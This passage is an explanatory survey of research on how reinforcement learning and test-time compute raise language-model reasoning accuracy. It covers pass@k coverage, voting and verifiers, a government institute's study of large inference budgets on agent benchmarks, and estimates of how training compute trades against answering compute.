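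They then took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each problem within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. This fits the view that training makes existing abilities more reliable, but the problems are easy. A comparison with few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt, suggests that hard problems may be different. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training.

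### A few decisions in each solution

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined solutions to 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the full gain.

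Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The later choices were harder to imitate. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut pass@1 to 4.5%. Making the base model favour its most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model's advantage seems to come from making choices that suit the solution so far.

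The hybrid's results also cast doubt on coverage as a measure of what a model learns in training. With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the base model 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. These results suggest that the trained model's choices can be useful on problems that it does not solve itself, even though the similar scores of the base and trained models would usually be taken to mean that training added nothing to the model's range. The trained model may miss those problems because its solutions have become too similar to each other. Its 16 solutions to a problem began in 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 for the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this proves that the trained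 model found reasoning unavailable to the base model.

When a solution depends on a few decisions, greater reliability is hard to distinguish from new ability. Suppose a solution requires five correct choices and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will write the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts on average. If training raises each rate to 80%, the model will succeed in 33% of attempts. The base model could already make each choice correctly, but the ability to solve the whole problem is new in practice. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026) cites synthetic experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned combinations they had not seen.

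### Are large numbers of attempts a fair test?

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the Qwen base model reached 100% with 1,024 attempts, but random guessing would reach 99% with 16. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. To check for guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME 2024, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model had one for 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up with the trained models in programming, where guessing is harder because a program must pass every unit test. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could change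 close comparisons. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which counting only correctly reasoned solutions changed the result.

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and their training was short by the standards of the leading companies. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a June 2025 model that they describe as close to the frontier, but this was one preliminary test, and the model is now well behind the best. Meta reports that pass@16 rose along with pass@1 during Muse Spark's training, but that does not settle the question either, because 16 attempts may be too few. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the trained Qwen model was still ahead at 16 attempts on MATH500 and AIME 2024, the two maths sets where it had fallen behind by 1,024 attempts.

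A solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is also of little use to someone who needs one good answer, unless they can run all the attempts and have a verifier pick it out. Such rare solutions may be less useful as training material too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own correct solutions to logic questions that the models had failed at first but solved within eight further attempts. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on one test from 50.3% to 62.6%. The gain came from questions that the model solved in the first few of these attempts, while those that took longer added nothing overall. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so some of the late successes may have been guesses.

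Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that the model has produced at least once. If each attempt has probability p of finding a solution, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a solution that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many attempts to find. A group of 16 or even 512 attempts will almost never include a solution with a probability of one in a million, unless practice on related problems or a few worked examples first make it more likely.

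## How does accuracy grow with compute spent on answering?

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by whether a language model spends test-time compute on one line of reasoning, on several finished attempts, or on choosing among unfinished ones. These methods fail in different ways, so the effect of ten times as much test-time compute depends on which method the system uses.

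### One long line of reasoning

Reasoning models learn to write long solutions during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. A developer can also force a model to continue, for example by blocking the token that ends its reasoning. Both methods spend all the extra compute on a single attempt, which is simple to organise. But if that attempt starts from a misreading of the problem, the model has to correct the error within the same attempt.

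How much a model gains from longer reasoning may depend on how long it reasoned in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving once they used about as much compute on a task as they ever had in training. A model trained with up to 100,000 tokens of reasoning would then do no better with a million. Tillman believes companies began to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in fields such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress.

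Tillman calls improvement beyond the training limit "compute extrapolation" and describes it with a ceiling and a slope. A ceiling of 20 means performance stops rising at 20 times the training limit. A slope of 0.5 means the model gains half as much beyond the limit as the earlier trend would predict. Outsiders can rarely measure either, because they don't know how much compute a company used per task in training. Many published curves are also too short to help. Ord notes that they usually stop before current context limits, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's million tokens.

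### Why repeated sampling gives a smooth curve

If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt at a hard problem succeeds independently with a small probability p. Coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, then rises abruptly when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis. It is about 10% when k is about 0.1/p, 63% at 1/p, and 90% at 2.3/p, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts.

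The problems in a benchmark vary in difficulty, so some take more attempts to solve than others. In a hypothetical benchmark where p is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, each tenfold range contains a quarter of the problems. The table compares this benchmark with a single problem and with an easier benchmark, where p is spread evenly on a linear scale from 0 to 1.

| Attempts per problem | One problem, p = 0.01 | Benchmark, logarithmic spread | Benchmark, ordinary spread |
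|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% | 99% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 99.99% |

On the first benchmark, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 21 to 24 percentage points to coverage until few unsolved problems remain. This trend is close to log-linear, although no individual problem follows one. On the second benchmark, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so coverage flattens early. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to p^α when p is small, the unsolved share falls as a power law, k^(−α). Problems with a success rate of zero are never solved, so they cap coverage below 100%. The shape of a coverage curve therefore depends as much on the mix of problems as on the model.

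In 2021, OpenAI measured Codex's coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with 100 attempts per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling a subject of scaling research and found that coverage kept rising smoothly over thousands of attempts. Turning that coverage into correct answers requires a way to choose among the attempts.

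### Choosing one answer

A perfect verifier accepts every correct attempt and rejects the rest, so accuracy equals coverage. Without a verifier, a system can return the most common answer among its attempts, which is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached its highest score on AIME 2024.

Accuracy from voting levels off because each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%. With enough attempts, the vote is almost certain to be right. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40% instead, the vote is almost certain to be wrong, although a single attempt would be right 30% of the time. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems for which the model's most probable answer is correct. With a perfect verifier, more attempts can still raise accuracy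 on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong answer with probability q, and the system returns the first answer that passes. The probability that this answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones (q = 1%). An accepted answer is then correct 99% of the time if the chance p that an attempt is correct is 50%, but only 50% of the time if p is 1%, and 9% if p is 0.1%. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. A verifier that works well on easy problems, such as a set of unit tests that misses some bugs, can therefore be nearly useless on the hard problems for which people most want repeated sampling.

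When no program can check the answer, a system can use best-of-N, in which a second model scores N attempts and the system returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, so does the chance that some wrong attempt has a feature that the scoring model overrates. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and later fall, as Hariri and colleagues describe. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions. Some selection methods compare every attempt with every other, so the compute needed to choose an answer can grow with the square of N.

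A system can also give some problems more attempts than others. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, most of a shared budget of attempts should go to the second. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies how to allocate such a budget. Hariri and colleagues cite it as evidence that adapting the number of attempts to a problem's difficulty can work better than using a fixed number.

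### Searching partial solutions and using several agents

Tree search is designed to avoid spending a whole attempt on a bad start. A model that makes each of five necessary choices correctly 10% of the time needs 100,000 complete attempts on average to get all five right. If a verifier can check each choice immediately, the model needs only about ten tries per choice, or 50 in total.

How much compute search saves depends on how reliably it can judge partial solutions. Game programs can do this well, and in Hex a larger search raised a program's rating until the rating levelled off. A partial proof or computer program is harder to judge. It may look promising but lead nowhere, and a search that discards the right start may never find the correct solution. Many systems combine methods, for example by searching for several complete solutions and then voting among them.

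Agents running in parallel can each work alone, which is the same as repeated sampling, or they can divide a task and exchange results. If they work together, their attempts are not independent, so the coverage formula no longer applies. They may succeed where separate agents would fail, or all repeat one agent's mistake. Ord mentions two recent, highly capable swarms of OpenAI agents, one with 1,200 members, and asks how such a swarm's abilities grow as it gains members. The controlled study described next tests only agents that work separately.

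### Seven benchmarks and up to 100 million tokens

Since 2024, attention has moved from short maths answers to agents that use tools over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how such agents use large compute budgets (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. It also included earlier results from its cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models.

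The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced maths), HealthBench Hard (medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects). The cybersecurity tests were a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find hidden text, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

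Each model made five runs per task under each condition, with a budget that counted both the tokens it read and those it wrote. When its working text exceeded 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended if it kept submitting the same one. In one condition, the model learned whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, what it scored. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. On the cybersecurity tests, the model always learned when it had succeeded.

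The next table shows how much scores rose, averaged over models and both conditions, between the largest budget commonly used for each benchmark and the largest in this study. The fifth column gives the rise per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
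| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Opus 4.6, and Opus 4 with feedback |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Capture the flag | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
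| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

Accuracy on TerminalBench rose at a rate of 9 points per tenfold increase in budget. This suggests that there is room for improvement beyond the usual budgets, although McFadyen and colleagues conclude that there is little. The measured gain was small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget nearly doubled but accuracy barely rose. FrontierMath's large gain of 11.7 points is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems.

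All six models' accuracy levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, but no model's did before 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, five models' accuracy levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the others. In The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, probably because the task was too hard for it. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

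These labels depend on a strict threshold. A curve counts as flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two more successes out of 500 runs in that last doubling are enough for a curve to count as still growing. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one is enough. The labels are therefore better evidence about patterns shared by all the models on a benchmark than about any single curve.

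Accuracy also flattened partly because the models ran out of new answers long before they used up their tokens. Without feedback, repeated answers ended 92% to 100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. A different prompt or set of tools might have kept the models searching, so these plateaus do not show that more compute would be useless under every method.

### What newer models do with a large budget

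A model is hard to describe with one number if its score keeps rising as more is spent on answering. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, discusses reporting the score at a very high level of spending, which is well defined only if the score stops rising. An alternative is to report the spending needed to reach a fixed score, but this gives no finite number for a model that never reaches it.

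If newer models needed the same fraction of older models' compute at every score, their curves would be the older curves shifted left on a logarithmic axis. McFadyen and colleagues tested for such reductions in compute by comparing how many tasks each model solved in at least two runs, how often it solved those tasks, and how many output tokens it used to solve them. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this comparison, which excluded The Last Ones, and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four benchmarks but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

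On those two benchmarks, the newer models therefore improved mainly in what they could achieve with a large budget. A test with a small budget can miss this improvement, because an older and a newer model may both run out of tokens before solving the hard tasks that separate them. Another possible explanation for the FrontierMath gains is that the newer models' training data included the public problems used in the study.

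### Feedback and parallel attempts

Allowing more than one submission improved scores on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the end of the run, the average score rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On most of them, nearly all of the gain came within three or four submissions, but on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13.

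Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. Feedback that an answer is wrong can prompt the model to try another approach. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. Programmers can often get such feedback by running tests, but people asking expert questions usually have no source of correct answers, so the accuracy with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam overstates what most users could obtain.

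McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget. Which is better depends on how many tokens a solution requires. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time with a million tokens, ten such runs have a 97% chance of solving it at least once. But if a problem needs at least two million tokens, all ten runs will fail.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
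|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |

Parallel runs helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where each attempt takes few tokens. For HealthBench, the comparison counts any score above the median of 0.38 as a success. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to use tools and build on earlier steps, so splitting the budget between runs was worthwhile only when the budget was near its maximum. Newer models gained less from parallel runs on every benchmark. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, which suggests that they had become better at using a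 long run. The figures for ten runs assume that someone can recognise a successful run.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

The study counts a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer, so none of its curves can fall. This measure is closer to coverage than to final-answer accuracy. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores did not change. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best submission.

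*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to elicit such failures, where models become less accurate as they reason for longer. The tasks include simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. A model may ignore these details when it answers quickly but start to use them as it keeps reasoning.

Other researchers have found that accuracy in maths and logic can rise and then fall as the reasoning gets longer. This could be partly because models write more on hard problems, so length would be a sign of difficulty and not the cause of the errors. Experiments that vary the length of reasoning on the same questions avoid this confusion. Gema and colleagues showed that longer reasoning can do harm, but they designed their tasks to produce this effect, so their results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

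### How accuracy falls with problem size

Another way to measure the value of reasoning is to make the same kind of problem larger. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) gave five models four simple tasks: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string of n digits contains an even or odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. Values of n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems of each size. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and all had learned to reason from solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

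The probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p0 is the success rate the curve implies for a problem of size zero, and p∞ is the floor it approaches for very large problems. This floor can be near 50% when there are only two possible answers. The scale ν determines how quickly performance declines. One would expect an exponential decline if each additional number added the same small risk of a mistake that the model fails to correct.

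On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. It scaled with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size let it handle sums about 1.6 times as long. The exponent was also between zero and one on the other three tasks.

This exponential limits what repeated sampling can achieve. If p0 is 1 and the floor is zero, the smallest model adds 100 numbers correctly in about 2% of attempts and 200 numbers in about 0.05%. It would need about 44 attempts on average to add 100 numbers correctly and nearly 2,000 to add 200. Even with a perfect verifier, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it add only about 60 more numbers. The same curve gives the largest model a 58% chance of adding 200 numbers correctly in one attempt.

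Laber and colleagues also counted the tokens in correct answers. On the list task, doubling the list's length increased the number of tokens by 43 to 48%. Larger models did not use clearly fewer tokens than smaller ones on any of the four tasks, so their correct answers took more compute, because a larger model takes more compute to generate each token. But this is weak evidence that model size has no effect on the number of tokens. On the list task, the 95% interval for a model ten times larger runs from about half as many tokens to 1.8 times as many.

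The result also doesn't conflict with the savings that McFadyen and colleagues found in newer models, because those models differ from older ones in training as well as size. Laber's models all imitated the same teacher, so they may have copied the length of its answers. Training that rewards short solutions, which Meta used for Muse Spark, might produce a different result.

### Tokens compared with working hours

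People also solve larger problems by spending more time on them, and Ord asks whether an AI gains as much from ten times as many tokens as a person does from ten times as much time. A chart that METR published with its tests of GPT-5 provides some evidence by showing how an agent's time horizon rises with the money spent on running it. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.

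Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* analyses the chart by dividing the cost of a task by the time it would take a person. By this measure, a human software engineer costs about $120 per hour regardless of task length. An AI agent's hourly cost first falls to a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot, and then rises as the agent's time horizon levels off. For xAI's Grok 4, the hourly cost was $0.40 at the sweet spot and $13 at the start of the plateau, which Ord places where a 10% increase in spending extends the time horizon by only 1%.

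GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. At that rate, spending ten times as much roughly doubles the time horizon, whereas an engineer with ten times the budget could complete a task ten times as long.

The engineer's line is straight largely by definition, since the chart measures a task by the time people need for it. The line therefore doesn't show how much a person would gain from spending more time on a given problem, especially one that is too hard for them. Up to the sweet spot, an agent's spending resembles ordinary work, in which effort grows no faster than the size of the task. Beyond it, the agent spends more and more on tasks near the limit of its ability. The comparison shows that agents reached this limit within the range of tasks tested.

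The plateaus may also look flatter than they were, because some models didn't submit their answers until the budget had almost run out, and the progress they were still making doesn't appear in the chart. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and Ord suspects that they were several times too high. If so, the hourly costs would be lower, but the 25-fold ratio would stay the same. The costs are also out of date, because the price of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). A lower price per token divides every cost on an agent's curve by the same factor, so it doesn't change how quickly the returns diminish.

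## How much answering compute is a unit of training compute worth?

A developer can raise a model's accuracy by using more compute once, for reinforcement learning, or by using more test-time compute on every query. To compare the two, Ord used charts that OpenAI had published about its reasoning models. In October 2025, he estimated that ten times as much reinforcement learning compute brought the same gain as only about three times as much test-time compute.

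### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1 with two charts of the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against reinforcement learning compute, and the other plots it against test-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and the points in each chart lie close to a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord found a later version with relative values, which shows that each axis covers a factor of about 100.

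In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the slopes off these charts. With 100 times more test-time compute, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The second slope is about half the first, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of training compute. A gain that takes 100 times more test-time compute would take about 10,000 times more training compute.

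The figure of 10,000 depends on rounding. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training, gaining 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times more training.

Ord found that 100 times more test-time compute also raised scores from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. He notes that scores for other models and benchmarks level off below 80% or rise at a different rate, often a slower one.

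OpenAI did not say how long o1's answers were at each point on the training chart. If they grew during training, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, then part of the rise came from test-time compute. Ord thinks most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which was probably its starting point. Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better at equal answer lengths, but it could also make good use of about 30 times more reasoning, and this raised its score much more.

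### Do o3 and GPT-5 fit the rule?

When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a single training curve for o1 and o3, with o1 spanning three orders of magnitude of compute and o3 a fourth. Accuracy on AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the slope in the o1 chart. The presenters did not explain the compute axis. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it probably shows reinforcement learning compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

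This curve may also mix the two kinds of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) describes an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and reasoning at test time. Ord therefore also compares the models across a range of answer lengths. He finds that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for ten times as much training compute, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2. This is his best evidence, though it doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of other changes between the models, including any better data or methods.

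GPT-5 matches o3 on SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with about a third of the tokens. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so the comparison can't test the rule.

### From 10,000 to a million

Ord then estimates how much reinforcement learning would match one GPT generation. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. He takes this to be worth 1,000 times more test-time compute, citing Jones and a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. He then doubles the orders of magnitude to convert this to reinforcement learning compute, which gives a 1,000,000-fold increase.

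Jones's own figure is lower. In Hex, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more test-time compute. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace about 225 times more test-time compute, and 10,000 times more training would replace about 51,000 times more, a twentieth of Ord's estimate. In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson expect 100 to 1,000 times more test-time compute to replace about 100 times more training on tasks that involve sequential reasoning. Ord used the top of that range.

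More recently, Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared the best in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

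| Source of the rate | Test-time compute worth 100 times more pre-training | Implied increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from token counts | 207 times | 43,000 times |
| Jones | 225 times | 51,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 630 times | 400,000 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end (Ord's choice) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

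Even this range may be too narrow. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord had earlier interpreted Jones and the 2023 study as showing that ten times more test-time compute is often worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training compute. On that reading, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take between 10,000 and 100 million times more reinforcement learning compute.

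Jones's rate also isn't the one Ord needs, between pre-training and test-time compute, because the training in Hex is reinforcement learning through self-play. If it bears on Ord's argument at all, it is as evidence about the rate between reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning was equivalent to 15 times as much test-time compute in Hex, but only 3 times as much in the o1 charts. Reinforcement learning can therefore be about five times more valuable, in these terms, than it was for o1.

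Ord's practical conclusion is that reinforcement learning alone can't deliver a GPT generation. If the o1 slope holds, that is true whether the increase in compute needed is a million times or 51,000 times. In the paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that a million times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4 would require five new data centres for every one of its 200,000 GPUs, and five years of the world's electricity production. An increase of 51,000 times would still take about ten billion GPUs running for as long as Grok 4's training did.

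### No single rate

The amount of answering compute needed to replace training compute depends on how strong the system already is. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiments, weak programs needed about 40 times more search to match the benefit of ten times more training. Near perfect play, they needed only about five times more search. At perfect play, neither more training nor more search could improve the result.

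The exchange rate also depends on whether the answers can be checked. When checking is easy to automate, as in programming with tests, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that 100,000 to a million times more test-time compute could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They had little confidence in this estimate because it extended the fitted curve to twice the range of the data. When the system could submit only ten programs, extra test-time compute stopped replacing training compute after about a 28-fold increase, which replaced ten times more training compute. Their data came from before reasoning models, and they had too little to estimate a rate for longer chains of thought.

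The benefit of extra answering compute depends on the task, even for two models from the same family. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times more training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more. More training generally brought higher scores at every token budget, and scores levelled off as token use grew, so extra tokens could make up for less training only to a point.

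*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which more training replaced a great deal of sampling. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and built a system around it called o1-ioi. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and hand-designed rules chose 50 per problem to submit. It scored 213 points, and 362 when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, which was just above the gold-medal threshold. A version of o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from only about 1,000 programs by taking those with the longest reasoning. o3 also had newer training data, which may account for some of the improvement.

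In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that using more test-time compute is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks that a model can already solve with enough test-time compute. But more reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of test-time compute, so for these tasks a unit of training compute has no equivalent in test-time compute.

### Does a rollout teach only one bit?

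Ord also has a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares the information a model receives per token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, but a model well into pre-training can already predict much of the text, so each token gives it only about 3 new bits. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a signal of whether its answer was right. That signal carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens per task gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. By these figures, pre-training supplies 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token.

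One bit is the maximum because a predictable result carries less information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result is worth

H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

This is one bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. *Bits per sample* treats information per FLOP as the product of samples per FLOP and bits per sample. Long rollouts reduce the number of samples per FLOP, and very hard or very easy problems reduce the number of bits per sample.

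Experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, support the count of at most one bit per attempt. The paper tests LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA adds 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much, and did as well as training all the weights. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Ord's figures imply about 3 × 10^13 bits for GPT-4's pre-training, roughly six million times as many.

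Yet those few bits greatly raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME, so the count must miss most of what determines the gain. It leaves out the knowledge already in the model. If a model checks its work in half of its solutions, and those solutions succeed more often, a few hundred rewards could be enough to make it check nearly every time, because it already knows how to check.

Without that knowledge, a model learns very little from being told only whether its answer is right. To learn a random number between 1 and 1,000, it needs just one example that gives the answer, but about 500 guesses on average if it is told only "right" or "wrong". *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports that learning from the answer was far more efficient in 60 small training runs on this kind of task, as the theory predicts.

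*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the bits also differ in usefulness. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is about wording that has little to do with any given task, while the reward depends on success at the task itself. As evidence, the essay notes that reinforcement learning works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful solutions, even though fine-tuning has a target for every token.

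That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information in them is which solutions passed. If rewards are 1 and 0 and the method doesn't subtract the group's average, the basic reinforcement learning update is the same as imitating the successful solutions. The advantage over fine-tuning must then come from something else, such as learning from failures.

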